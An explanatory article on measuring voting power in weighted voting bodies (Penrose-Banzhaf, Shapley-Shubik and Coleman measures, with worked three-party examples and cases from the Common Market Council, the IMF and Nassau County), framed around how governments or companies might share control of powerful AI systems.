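# Measuring real influence in weighted multi-party control over powerful AI systems

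## Votes, thresholds and the shared control of AI

In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes once the votes in favour reach a set total. Shareholders and the member states of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) vote this way. A member's voting power is its ability to change the outcome, which can differ widely from its share of the votes. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because several governments, companies or trustees may come to share control of a powerful system. A party could negotiate for a large block of votes and still have no influence over decisions.

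In a body of three parties, A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. This system is usually written as [51; 50, 49, 1], and the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* presents it as a famous example. Judging by vote counts alone, A and B appear nearly equal and C appears to have almost no influence.

No party can reach 51 votes alone. A and B together have 99, A and C have exactly 51, and B and C have 50, one short. All three together have 100. So three sets of parties can pass a proposal: A with B, A with C, and all three.

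Removing A makes every one of these sets fail. Removing B makes only the pair A and B fail, because the full group without B still has the 51 votes of A and C. Removing C makes only the pair A and C fail, because the full group without C still has 99 votes. A therefore makes the difference in three cases, and B and C in one each. B's 49 votes give it the same influence as C's single vote, because each is useful only as a partner for A, and A needs only one partner.

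### The basic terms

A body of this kind is a weighted voting game. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, define such a game by a list of non-negative weights and a positive number no larger than their sum. A proposal passes if the weights in favour add up to at least that number. Most of the literature calls this number a quota, but "threshold" is safer because at the IMF a quota determines a member's financial contribution.

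A winning coalition is a set of parties that can pass a decision by voting the same way, whether or not they have agreed to do so. A swing is a case in which one party can change the outcome by changing its vote, so A has three swings and B and C have one each.

A blocking coalition is a set of parties that can stop a decision by refusing to support it, because the remaining votes fall short of the threshold. In the example, blocking takes 50 votes, which leaves the other parties with 50, one short of the 51 required. A can block alone, and B and C can block together, but B cannot block alone with 49 votes. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, uses the term only for sets that can stop a decision but cannot pass one. The definition above also covers sets that can do both.

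A party has a veto if nothing can pass without it. Party A has one, though it cannot pass anything by itself. A party can hold a veto with far less than half the votes. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists the United States at 16.49%.

A dictator can pass or stop any decision alone. If one vote moves from B to A, giving [51; 51, 48, 1], A becomes a dictator. B and C are then dummies, meaning that they have votes but never a swing. A body can also have a dummy without having a dictator. If the votes stay as they were originally and the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer pass a decision together. Every decision then needs both A and B, so each of them has a veto and C is a dummy. Luxembourg was a dummy of this kind in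 the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972.

When the threshold is more than half the votes, three parties can form only five kinds of body. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Voting Systems—Without Weights* names each one. Small changes to the original example produce all five.

| Body | Winning coalitions | Swings of A, B, C | Textbook name |
|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 50, 49, 1] | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | Chair veto |
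| [51; 51, 48, 1] | A, AB, AC, ABC | 4, 0, 0 | Dictator |
| [52; 50, 49, 1] | AB, ABC | 2, 2, 0 | Clique |
| [51; 49, 49, 2] | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 | Majority |
| [100; 50, 49, 1] | ABC | 1, 1, 1 | Consensus |

Between the top row and the "majority" row, one vote has moved from A to C. A loses its veto and all three parties now have exactly equal influence, although two of them have 49 votes and the other has 2. In the "clique" and "consensus" rows, only the threshold has changed. This matters in practice because, as Petróczy points out, weights usually follow from contributions or earlier agreements and are hard to renegotiate, while the threshold is generally not constrained in this way.

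The model allows only yes and no votes, so it does not cover abstention. A single list of weights also cannot express every real rule. For example, a treaty may require both a two-thirds majority of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the members, so a proposal must win two voting games at once. One can still count swings under such a rule, but the count has to check both conditions.

Votes can be a good guide to power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, showed in a 1788 pamphlet that the two are not the same, as Felsenthal and Machover recount in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004). Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc, giving the large states more than their fair share of power. His fear was unfounded, because with thirteen blocs, the largest holding 10 of 65 votes, and a threshold of 33, each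 state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes. Under certain conditions, the ratio of two members' power approaches the ratio of their votes as a body grows and no member dominates it. Votes are a less reliable guide in small bodies, especially those with one very large member, and plans for sharing control of AI often have that structure.

### Why control of AI might be shared, and how

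The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) currently make most of the decisions about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In voting terms, the outsider is a dummy with zero votes. Companies are in much the same position towards one another, since each can slow its own work but not a rival's. One example the paper gives of the alternative is a rocket launch, in which every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch. This matches the "consensus" row of the table, where everyone has a veto.

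Another argument for shared control comes from fear of concentrated power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours a project that several governments sponsor and oversee, because this would constrain each of them and make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The drawbacks it lists are more bureaucracy, a risk of falling behind competitors, and more parties who must keep the technology secure. The benefit depends on the partners being able to stop the largest member when it matters. If they had 48% of the votes but no swings, they would face these drawbacks without constraining anyone, at least through their votes.

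Shared control can take the form of company shares and boards, of an international body, or of keys that several holders must combine.

In a company, shareholders vote by weight, and some classes of shares may carry many votes each. Directors usually have one vote each. A trust may choose some of the directors, so the result of one vote determines who votes in the next. Researchers already apply measures of voting power to firms. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to trace control through webs of ownership, calls one such measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, a key tool for this purpose. The index is based on how often a shareholder turns a losing side into a winning one, which cannot be worked out from the size of their holding alone.

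Governments would more likely set up an international organisation and give its members either equal votes or votes in proportion to what they contribute. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note, reports that in the period after the Second World War about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes. Weighting makes powerful states more willing to join, but it also raises the risk that they will exploit weaker ones. Weaker states recognise this risk, and developing countries pushed against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

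The remaining form is technical. In a k-of-n scheme, n parties hold parts of a cryptographic key, and any k of them can act together while fewer cannot. This too is a weighted voting game, with equal weights. A 3-of-5 scheme is written [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Nobody has a veto, but any three holders who refuse form a blocking coalition. Mathematics enforces the threshold, whereas a board relies on a charter and the courts. The key might unlock a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and are unrelated to voting weights.

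These forms can overlap. Forethought's proposed AGI project combines weighted votes among governments, model weights that the founding members hold in encrypted parts, and data-centre "kill switches" that the leaders of every founding member can access. If any one of those leaders could use a switch alone, that leader's country would have a veto over running the machines, which an analysis of the votes alone would miss.

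### Votes held, voting power and influence in fact

"Influence" in these arrangements can mean the votes a party holds, its voting power under the rules (a priori voting power), or its actual effect on what the body does (influence in fact). A treaty, charter or share register records the votes. The swings measure a priori voting power, which depends only on the weights and the threshold, not on what the parties want.

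Felsenthal and Machover illustrate the difference between voting power and influence with the European Union's Council of Ministers, where the four largest states had ten votes each from 1995. This rule gave them equal voting power, but it did not give them equal influence and nobody intended it to, since a state's influence also depends on its diplomatic skill, its political clout, how far its preferences are from those of the other states and how strongly it holds them. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, a formal equality that does not guarantee equal results.

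Critics object that a measure that ignores preferences is worthless in practice. For example, suppose A and B in the three-party body never vote the same way. The only winning coalition that can form is then A with C, so nothing passes without C, and B can neither pass nor block anything despite its 49 votes. If A and C never vote together instead, A needs B to pass anything. The formal count is one swing each for B and C in both cases.

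That is a fair objection to using the count to predict next month's vote, but it has less force when the count is used to judge a constitution, because preferences vary from one issue to the next and the drafters of a rule meant to last for decades cannot know them. Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 published what Felsenthal and Machover regard as the first properly scientific study of voting power, defended the assumption of random voting on similar grounds. He argued that nobody can easily predict a representative's future decisions, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. This defence is weaker for a body whose members have known and stable alliances, which may well be true of allied governments or investors in the same company.

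Some influence does not show up in votes. *The AI Power Disparity Index* reviews theories of power that include the ability to suppress debate and so keep a question from coming up. A party that controls the agenda can get what it wants without ever casting a deciding vote. Formal votes are also rare on the IMF's Executive Board, which strives for consensus. Voting power may still matter there, because members can work out who would win a vote, but its effect will not appear in the voting record. The AI Power Disparity Index itself is still a design for measuring how power shifts among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI. It would combine their resources with their means of influencing one another, using indicators chosen by panels of experts.

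Different evidence bears on each kind of influence. Documents show how many votes a party holds. Theory shows which measure of voting power follows from which assumptions, and the figures can then be calculated from the rules, but neither theory nor calculation can show that real influence matches those figures. Laboratory experiments come closer to testing this, because researchers can change only the weights and watch how people bargain. Field observation compares the measures with influence in real bodies. Dennis Leech's study of large corporations, which Felsenthal and Machover cite, compared two indices with expert judgment of how much power big shareholders really had. Case histories record what happened when a party tried to use the power it had on paper, though a single case rarely separates the effect of the rules from that of the people involved.

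Researchers have seldom applied formal voting power analysis to proposals for AI. Forethought's overview of what an AI project might borrow from existing organisations lists weights and thresholds but does not count swings. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves membership and voting shares to future work. Analysts therefore have to calculate many voting power figures for AI bodies directly from the published weights and threshold, by listing the winning coalitions and counting the swings, as with A, B and C. These figures are exact for the published rules, but they can be badly wrong about the body itself if two members have privately agreed to vote together, or if a company has not disclosed who holds its shares.

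## How voting power is measured

In the three-party body [51; 50, 49, 1], A has three swings and B and C have one each. The main measures of voting power all start from counts like these. They differ in which total they divide the count by and in whether they weight all swings equally.

### Swings as a probability

In 1946, Lionel Penrose began with a voter's success, meaning how often it is on the winning side. He reasoned that a more powerful voter should succeed more often. Suppose each party votes by tossing a fair coin, so the eight possible combinations of votes are equally likely. A gets its way in seven of them and loses only when it alone votes yes. B and C each get their way in five.

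Some of this success is luck, since even a dummy gets its way half the time. As Felsenthal and Machover explain, Penrose corrected for this by doubling the success rate and subtracting one, so that a dummy scores 0 and a dictator scores 1. A scores 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4, and B and C each score 2 × 5/8 − 1 = 1/4.

Counting swings leads to the same figures. B and C can vote in four ways between them, and A's three swings cover three of the four, so the probability that A has a swing is 3/4. In a body of n parties, the other n − 1 can vote in 2^(n−1) ways, which gives the general formula:

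Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a party = its number of swings ÷ 2^(n−1)

The measure can also be expressed in money. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. The most this person should pay to control a member's vote is that member's measure times £1 million. In the example, that is £750,000 for A's vote, £250,000 for B's block of 49 votes, and the same for C's single vote.

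Published figures sometimes differ by a factor of two. Penrose's 1946 paper used half the value above, and *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides by 2^n, which also halves every result. Under either convention, A would score 3/8.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf reached the same idea independently in 1965. He cared only about how one voter's power compares with another's, so the Banzhaf index divides each voter's swings by the total number of swings, which makes the shares sum to 1. The example has five swings, so A gets 3/5 and B and C get 1/5 each.

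Rescaling the Penrose-Banzhaf measure into the Banzhaf index loses information. Three equal parties each have a Banzhaf index of 1/3 whether a decision needs two of them or all three. Their Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 1/2 under the first rule and 1/4 under the second, because when everyone must agree, a party's vote changes the outcome only if both others vote yes. The index is therefore suitable for comparing parties within one body, but comparisons across bodies need the unscaled measure. Adding the parties' unscaled measures does not give a probability, because several parties can have a swing in the same vote. Under the first rule, the sum is 3/2.

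### Acting, preventing and initiating

The sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971; earlier version, Coleman 1968) examined every possible set of voters once, regardless of the order in which they vote.

Coleman's first figure, the power to act, describes the whole body. It is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2^n, the number of ways n members can vote yes or no. The example has three winning coalitions out of eight, so its power to act is 3/8. If each member voted by coin toss, three proposals in eight would pass on average.

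A party's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions. It measures how often the party could have stopped a passing proposal. A scores 3/3 = 1, as does any party with a veto, and B and C score 1/3 each. The power to initiate action is the number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. It measures how often the party could have rescued a failing proposal. Five of the eight sets lose (including the empty set), so A scores 3/5 and B and C score 1/5 each. These last scores equal the Banzhaf indices only because the example has the same number of swings as losing coalitions, five.

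The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two. For A this is 2 ÷ (1/1 + 5/3) = 3/4. This single figure does not show that A can block every proposal but rescue only three in five failing ones.

### Orders of joining

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different approach, drawn from game theory, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, the parties join in support of a proposal one at a time, and the party that turns a losing coalition into a winning one is the pivot. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is the pivot.

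Three parties can join in six orders. The pivot is B in ABC, C in ACB, and A in the other four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA). The index is therefore 4/6 = 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

With more parties it is quicker to count sets than orders. Suppose a party has a swing when it joins a set of s others. Those others could have arrived in s! orders, and the parties still to come could follow in (n − s − 1)! orders, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1 and 0! is 1. Since there are n! orders in total, the swing contributes

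s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

to the party's index. A has a swing when it joins B alone, which contributes 1! × 1! ÷ 3! = 1/6. Joining C alone adds another 1/6, and joining B and C together adds 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 2/6. The total is again 2/3.

Unlike Banzhaf's index, the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to swings in very small or very large coalitions than to swings in mid-sized ones. With five parties, a swing has a weight of 1/5 when the party joins none or all of the others, and 1/30 when it joins two of them (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*).

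The table applies every measure to the five possible three-party bodies. Where it gives one value for "each", all three parties have that value.

| Body | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 50, 49, 1] | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/8 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
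| [51; 51, 48, 1] | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| [52; 50, 49, 1] | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| [51; 49, 49, 2] | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| [100; 50, 49, 1] | 1/4 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/8 | 1 each | 1/7 each |

### What each index assumes about voters

Napel summarises Philip Straffin's way of comparing the two approaches, which assumes that every party votes yes with the same probability p. In the example, A has a swing unless B and C both vote no, so A's probability of having a swing is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². B has a swing when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's probability is p(1 − p).

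If p is 1/2, these formulas give 3/4 and 1/4, the Penrose-Banzhaf figures. If p is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, we average over that range. The average of 2p − p² is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which are the Shapley-Shubik figures. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure thus fits members who decide independently, while the Shapley-Shubik index fits members who respond to something in common, so that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone.

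In a small body, the choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices makes little difference. For five parties with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and a threshold of 51, Napel gives the largest party 44% on the Banzhaf index and 45% on the Shapley-Shubik index. The gap can be much larger when one large party faces many small ones. Petróczy calculates both indices for a body in which one member holds 20% of the votes, equal small members share the rest, and the threshold is 50%. The large member's Banzhaf index is about 48% with 50 small members and 99.9% with 300, while its Shapley-Shubik index stays at about 25%.

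If 300 small members vote by coin toss, close to half of them vote yes, and the large member's 20% almost always decides the outcome. If members instead join in a random order, the large member is the pivot only when it arrives after the small members have contributed between 30% and 50% of all votes. That range covers 20 of the 80 points they hold, so the large member is the pivot one quarter of the time. For a company with one big shareholder and many small ones, the big shareholder's measured power therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about voters.

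The usual defence of coin-tossing is that someone who knows only the rules has no reason to think one division of the members more likely than another. Max Albert objected that this principle of insufficient reason had been discredited long ago. Felsenthal and Machover reply that it leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas a body of n members has exactly 2^n divisions. Their reply answers the charge of incoherence but does not show that real members vote as if tossing coins, and critics say that recorded votes contradict both indices.

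High thresholds make the assumption even less realistic. If 20 equal members toss coins and a proposal needs 15 votes, it passes about 2% of the time, so the measure describes power in a situation that hardly ever arises. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, proposes that each member instead vote yes with a probability equal to the threshold, here 75%. The same proposal would then pass about 62% of the time. This no longer assumes complete ignorance about the members, but it is arguably closer to practice, since few sponsors would bring forward a proposal with a 2% chance of passing.

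### The axioms that separate the indices

One can also choose an index by listing properties it ought to have, called axioms, and proving that only one index has them all. Napel sets out three axioms that both the Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index satisfy, including anonymity and the null player property. Anonymity means that a party's score depends on its role in the rules, not on its name. The null player property means that a dummy scores zero.

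The transfer property is less obvious. Any two voting rules for the same parties can be combined into a lenient rule, which passes a proposal if either original rule would, and a strict rule, which passes it only if both would. The property requires the sum of a party's power under the two original rules to equal the sum of its power under the lenient and strict rules.

The running example, [51; 50, 49, 1], is the lenient combination of two rules, one that requires both A and B to agree and one that requires both A and C to agree. The strict combination requires all three parties to agree.

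If everyone's figures must also sum to 1, anonymity and the null player property give A and B 1/2 each when only their agreement matters, and give each party 1/3 when all three must agree. Transfer then fixes A's figure in the running example at 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and B's at 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6. These are the Shapley-Shubik values, derived without using orders of joining or probabilities.

If the figures must instead sum to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1), two-party agreement is still worth 1/2 to each party, but three-party agreement is worth only 1/4 to each. A's figure becomes 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 and B's becomes 1/4, which are the Penrose-Banzhaf values. Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies the first set of conditions, and Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979 that only the Penrose-Banzhaf measure satisfies the second. The two sets differ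 only in what the figures must sum to. Napel concedes that the Penrose-Banzhaf total is artificial as an axiom. Requiring a total of 1 is a substantial assumption, though it looks more natural, because it makes power a fixed quantity that the parties share.

The Banzhaf index fails the transfer property. It too gives each party 1/2 when two must agree and 1/3 when three must agree, so transfer would require 2/3 for A, but the index gives A 3/5.

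It is also reasonable to require that a party with more votes never have less power. Both classical indices meet this requirement in every weighted voting game, and they rank the parties in the same order. The Holler-Packel index, which counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, can violate it. In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], it gives the party with 20 votes 2/15 and each party with 15 votes 3/15. Researchers continue to propose requirements of this kind. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) compares the two classical measures with a newer one by Arash Abizadeh and Adrian Vetta.

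A theorem of this kind shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the index. It can also reveal an unstated assumption, such as the Shapley-Shubik index's assumption that the voters' power adds up to a fixed total, but it cannot show whether a particular company's directors decide independently, follow a common mood or bargain over every vote.

### Influence over a decision, or a share of a prize

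Felsenthal and Machover trace much of the confusion in the field to two ideas of power. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. They regard Penrose's measure as a measure of I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index as the best available candidate for P-power.

I-power assumes that members vote according to what they think of the proposal, so those who agree end up on the same side without negotiating. The outcome affects everyone, including those who voted against it. P-power assumes that members want to be on the winning side and to get a large share of the gains, so they first negotiate a binding agreement on how to divide them. Votes must be visible to others in this case, because under a secret ballot nobody could check who had kept the agreement.

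A decision to deploy a powerful AI model looks like a case for I-power. If the model is dangerous, the danger also falls on people who did not vote yes, and the winners cannot divide it among themselves. Coleman argued in 1971 that voting bodies usually decide what the body will do and only exceptionally divide spoils. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure suits this kind of vote, and Coleman's power to prevent is especially relevant when the main concern is whether a partner could stop a release.

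Napel recommends the Penrose-Banzhaf measure when an outsider proposes something that members can only accept or reject. If the members shape the proposal themselves along some scale, such as how many months of testing must come before release, he prefers the Shapley-Shubik index. In this interpretation, members join in order from the most enthusiastic to the least. The pivot is the most reluctant member whose support is still necessary, and can therefore extract concessions. The Shapley-Shubik index can thus describe influence over policy as well as shares of a prize, so the boundary between I-power and P-power is less clear than Felsenthal and Machover suggest.

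Dividing a model's profits is closer to P-power if the parties decide the split by vote. If a contract already pays them in proportion to their shares, there is nothing to bargain over. If they do bargain, the Shapley-Shubik index would give A two thirds of the profits in the running example, but other bargaining theories give quite different answers.

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes an index that assumes that only the smallest winning coalitions form and that their members split the prize equally. In the example, these coalitions are A with B and A with C, so A can expect 1/2 of the prize and B and C 1/4 each.

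To divide a surplus, Napel prefers the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition. It gives A everything, because B and C compete to be A's partner. If B received any share, A and C could drop B and divide that share between them, and A and B could do the same to C.

A's expected share is 50%, 67% or 100%, depending on the theory. This supports Felsenthal and Machover's complaint that no satisfactory general theory of bargaining exists for more than two players. They suspect that P-power may have no consistent mathematical form. Figures for I-power are more reliable, at least when parties cannot buy one another's votes. Once a government can offer money or computing time in return for support, a vote on deployment also becomes partly a negotiation over how to divide the benefits.

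### How a new member can raise an old member's power

Adding a member to a voting body can increase some existing members' power, even though it reduces each one's share of the votes. Brams and Affuso (1976) showed this in *Power and size*, where they called it the paradox of new members and found real cases in the US Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers.

Suppose a fourth party, D, joins the running example with 2 votes, and a proposal still needs more than half of all votes. The total rises from 100 to 102, so the threshold rises from 51 to 52, and the body becomes [52; 50, 49, 1, 2]. B's share of the votes falls from 49% to about 48%.

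A and C together have 51 votes, which is no longer enough to pass a proposal. When they vote yes and D votes no, B now decides the outcome. Adding D also makes it possible to pass a proposal without A, because B, C and D together have exactly the 52 votes needed, and B is essential to that coalition. B still decides the outcome when A is the only other party in favour.

B therefore has three swings out of a possible eight, up from one out of four, so its Penrose-Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The members now have twelve swings in all (five for A, three each for B and D, and one for C), so B's Banzhaf index rises from 20% to 25%. Its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 1/6 to 1/4. A no longer has a veto, and C is much less useful as a partner.

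A member's relative power can rise even when its absolute power does not. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose although its Penrose-Banzhaf measure fell, because most other members lost even more. In the example above, B's index and measure both rise.

Karos, in *A note on monotonic power indices, smaller coalitions and new members*, proves that the paradox follows from monotonicity, the idea that a better position under the rules should never mean less power, and that it can arise in every body that is not "strong". In a strong body, whenever one side lacks the votes to win, the opposing side has enough. [51; 50, 49, 1] is not strong, because if A votes against B and C, each side has 50 votes and neither can pass anything.

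Adding members does not always remove such effects. Napel gives a sequence in which one party has 1 vote, every other party has 2, and a simple majority decides. With four parties, the one-vote party is a dummy. Adding a fifth party makes it as powerful as each of the others, and adding a sixth makes it a dummy again. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2004) proves some cases of the theorem that power comes to match votes in large bodies. The theorem requires conditions that exclude sequences of this kind and, for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a threshold of half the votes.

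### Abstention

With abstention as a third option, n parties can vote in 3^n ways instead of 2^n, and the effect on voting power depends on how the rule treats abstentions. Suppose first that a proposal needs 51 votes in favour however many parties abstain. An abstention then has the same effect as a no, and the winning coalitions stay the same. If each party is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, its chance of supporting a proposal falls to 1/3. Putting p = 1/3 into the earlier formulas gives A a measure of 5/9 and B and C 2/9 each.

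Suppose that a proposal passes when the votes in favour outnumber the votes against. This is the same body as before unless parties can abstain. If they can, each party faces nine combinations of votes by the other two. Switching from no to yes changes the result in eight of the nine for A, four for B and two for C.

B now has twice the power of C because it outvotes C whenever A abstains. When A always took part, B's 49 votes gave it no more power than C's single vote. A charter that requires a majority of votes cast can therefore distribute power differently from one that requires a majority of all votes, even if the shares are identical.

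These figures assume that abstention is exactly as likely as a yes or a no, and Napel doubts that this assumption is compelling. Not knowing the members' preferences was a reasonable ground for giving yes and no equal chances, but it is little help in estimating how often members abstain. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) defines versions of the classical Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices for rules with several ordered options. In a three-voter example with three levels of support, the voters' Banzhaf indices are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the Shapley-Shubik figures differ from these by only about 3 percentage points in total.

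### Computing power in large bodies

For a small body, a computer can check every coalition in turn. In a simple method that Napel describes, the computer counts upwards in binary, and each digit represents one party's vote, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each additional party doubles the number of coalitions, so the IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10^57, far too many to check.

Generating functions avoid the list by grouping coalitions that have the same total weight. Each party with weight w contributes a factor (1 + x^w), where the 1 stands for leaving the party out and x^w for including it. To find A's swings in the running example, one multiplies the factors of the other two:

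(1 + x^49)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^49 + x^50

Each term represents a possible vote total for B and C, which can be 0, 1, 49 or 50. A has a swing when the others hold between 1 and 50 votes, because A's 50 votes then bring the total to at least 51. The totals 1, 49 and 50 qualify, so A has three swings. In a large body, many coalitions share the same total, and the number in front of each term is the number of coalitions with that total. Calculating the Shapley-Shubik index also requires tracking how many parties each coalition contains.

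Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method for the US Electoral College in 1962. Petróczy computes exact Banzhaf indices for all 191 IMF members with a related technique, binary decision diagrams, which also merges coalitions that lead to the same result. No known method is fast for every set of weights. De Raaij and colleagues note that even deciding whether a party has any power at all is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large group of problems with no known efficient general solution. The difficulty arises with many parties whose weights are large and irregular, so a board with a dozen seats poses no problem.

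The remaining option is sampling, in which a computer draws random coalitions, or random orders for the Shapley-Shubik index, and records how often each party has a swing. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for a party whose true measure is 1/4 will usually be within 0.01 of it. Sampling is much less informative about parties with very little power. A party with no swings in 10,000 draws might still have one in every 5,000, so only an exact count or a proof can establish that it is a dummy.

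## Calculations for existing bodies, from the Common Market to the IMF

### The Common Market's Council

The European Economic Community, or Common Market, began in 1958 with six member states, whose ministers met in a Council. For decisions by qualified majority, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the voting rule is written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

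Luxembourg was a dummy. Its single vote could change the outcome only if the other five states had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because their weights were all even numbers.

The other states' figures come from counting the coalitions that can pass a proposal. Leaving Luxembourg aside, there are seven. Four contain all three large states, with Belgium, the Netherlands, both or neither. The other three contain two large states together with both Belgium and the Netherlands. France belongs to six of the seven and is essential to five, because the coalition of all five states still has 12 votes if France leaves. Belgium is essential only to the three coalitions with two large states. Luxembourg's vote never changes the result, so each coalition can form with or without it, which doubles every count.

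| State | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 10 | 10/42 = 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 6 | 6/42 = 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large states had almost exactly the power that their votes suggest. Belgium and the Netherlands gained nearly all of what Luxembourg lacked.

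This count applies to proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other decisions, the Treaty of Rome also required at least four states to vote in favour. The three large states had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This gave Luxembourg one swing out of 42, which a calculation based only on the weights and the threshold would miss.

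*Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) traces the close academic interest in the Council's voting power to Brams and Affuso, who in 1976 pointed out Luxembourg's position. That position had already changed in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined and the Council became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it now had a swing whenever the others cast 39 or 40 votes in favour. The others can reach 40 in five ways (the four large states, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands) and cannot reach 39. These five swings gave Luxembourg a Banzhaf index of about 1.6%, a real case of the paradox of new members.

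### Nassau County and the courts

John Banzhaf published his index in a law review article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", and New York courts were soon using it. The best-known example is the Nassau County Board of Supervisors, which had six members from five towns and cities. Two of the six represented Hempstead, the largest town.

Textbooks usually give the board's weights in 1958 as [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1]. Any two of the three largest members have at least 16 votes, while one of them with all three small members has at most 14. The small members' votes therefore never affect the outcome. A large member has a swing when exactly one of the other two supports a proposal. This can happen in two ways, and the small members can vote in eight ways in each case, so each large member has 16 of the 48 swings.

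The example's arithmetic is more reliable than its history. Textbooks assign both 9s to Hempstead, which would give the town 60% of the votes. But the 1936 county charter barred any town's supervisors from casting more than 50%, as quoted by a federal appeals court in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984).

The fullest account of the litigation is in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York. It starts with a case from another county, *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), in which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted Banzhaf's idea as a legal test. A legislator's power to cast a decisive vote had to correspond roughly to the share of the population that the legislator represented. The court gave the example of a member who represents 60%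 of the people and casts 60% of the votes, and so has all the power under simple majority. Counties that wanted weighted voting had to defend it with computer analyses, and the court worried about a "mathematical quagmire".

The test was hard to satisfy because more than half the county lived in Hempstead. Giving the town's two supervisors votes in proportion to its population would let them pass anything they agreed on, but giving them fewer would prevent a majority of the people from getting its way. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the Court of Appeals struck down the existing plan, under which the town had 57.12% of the population and 49.6% of the votes.

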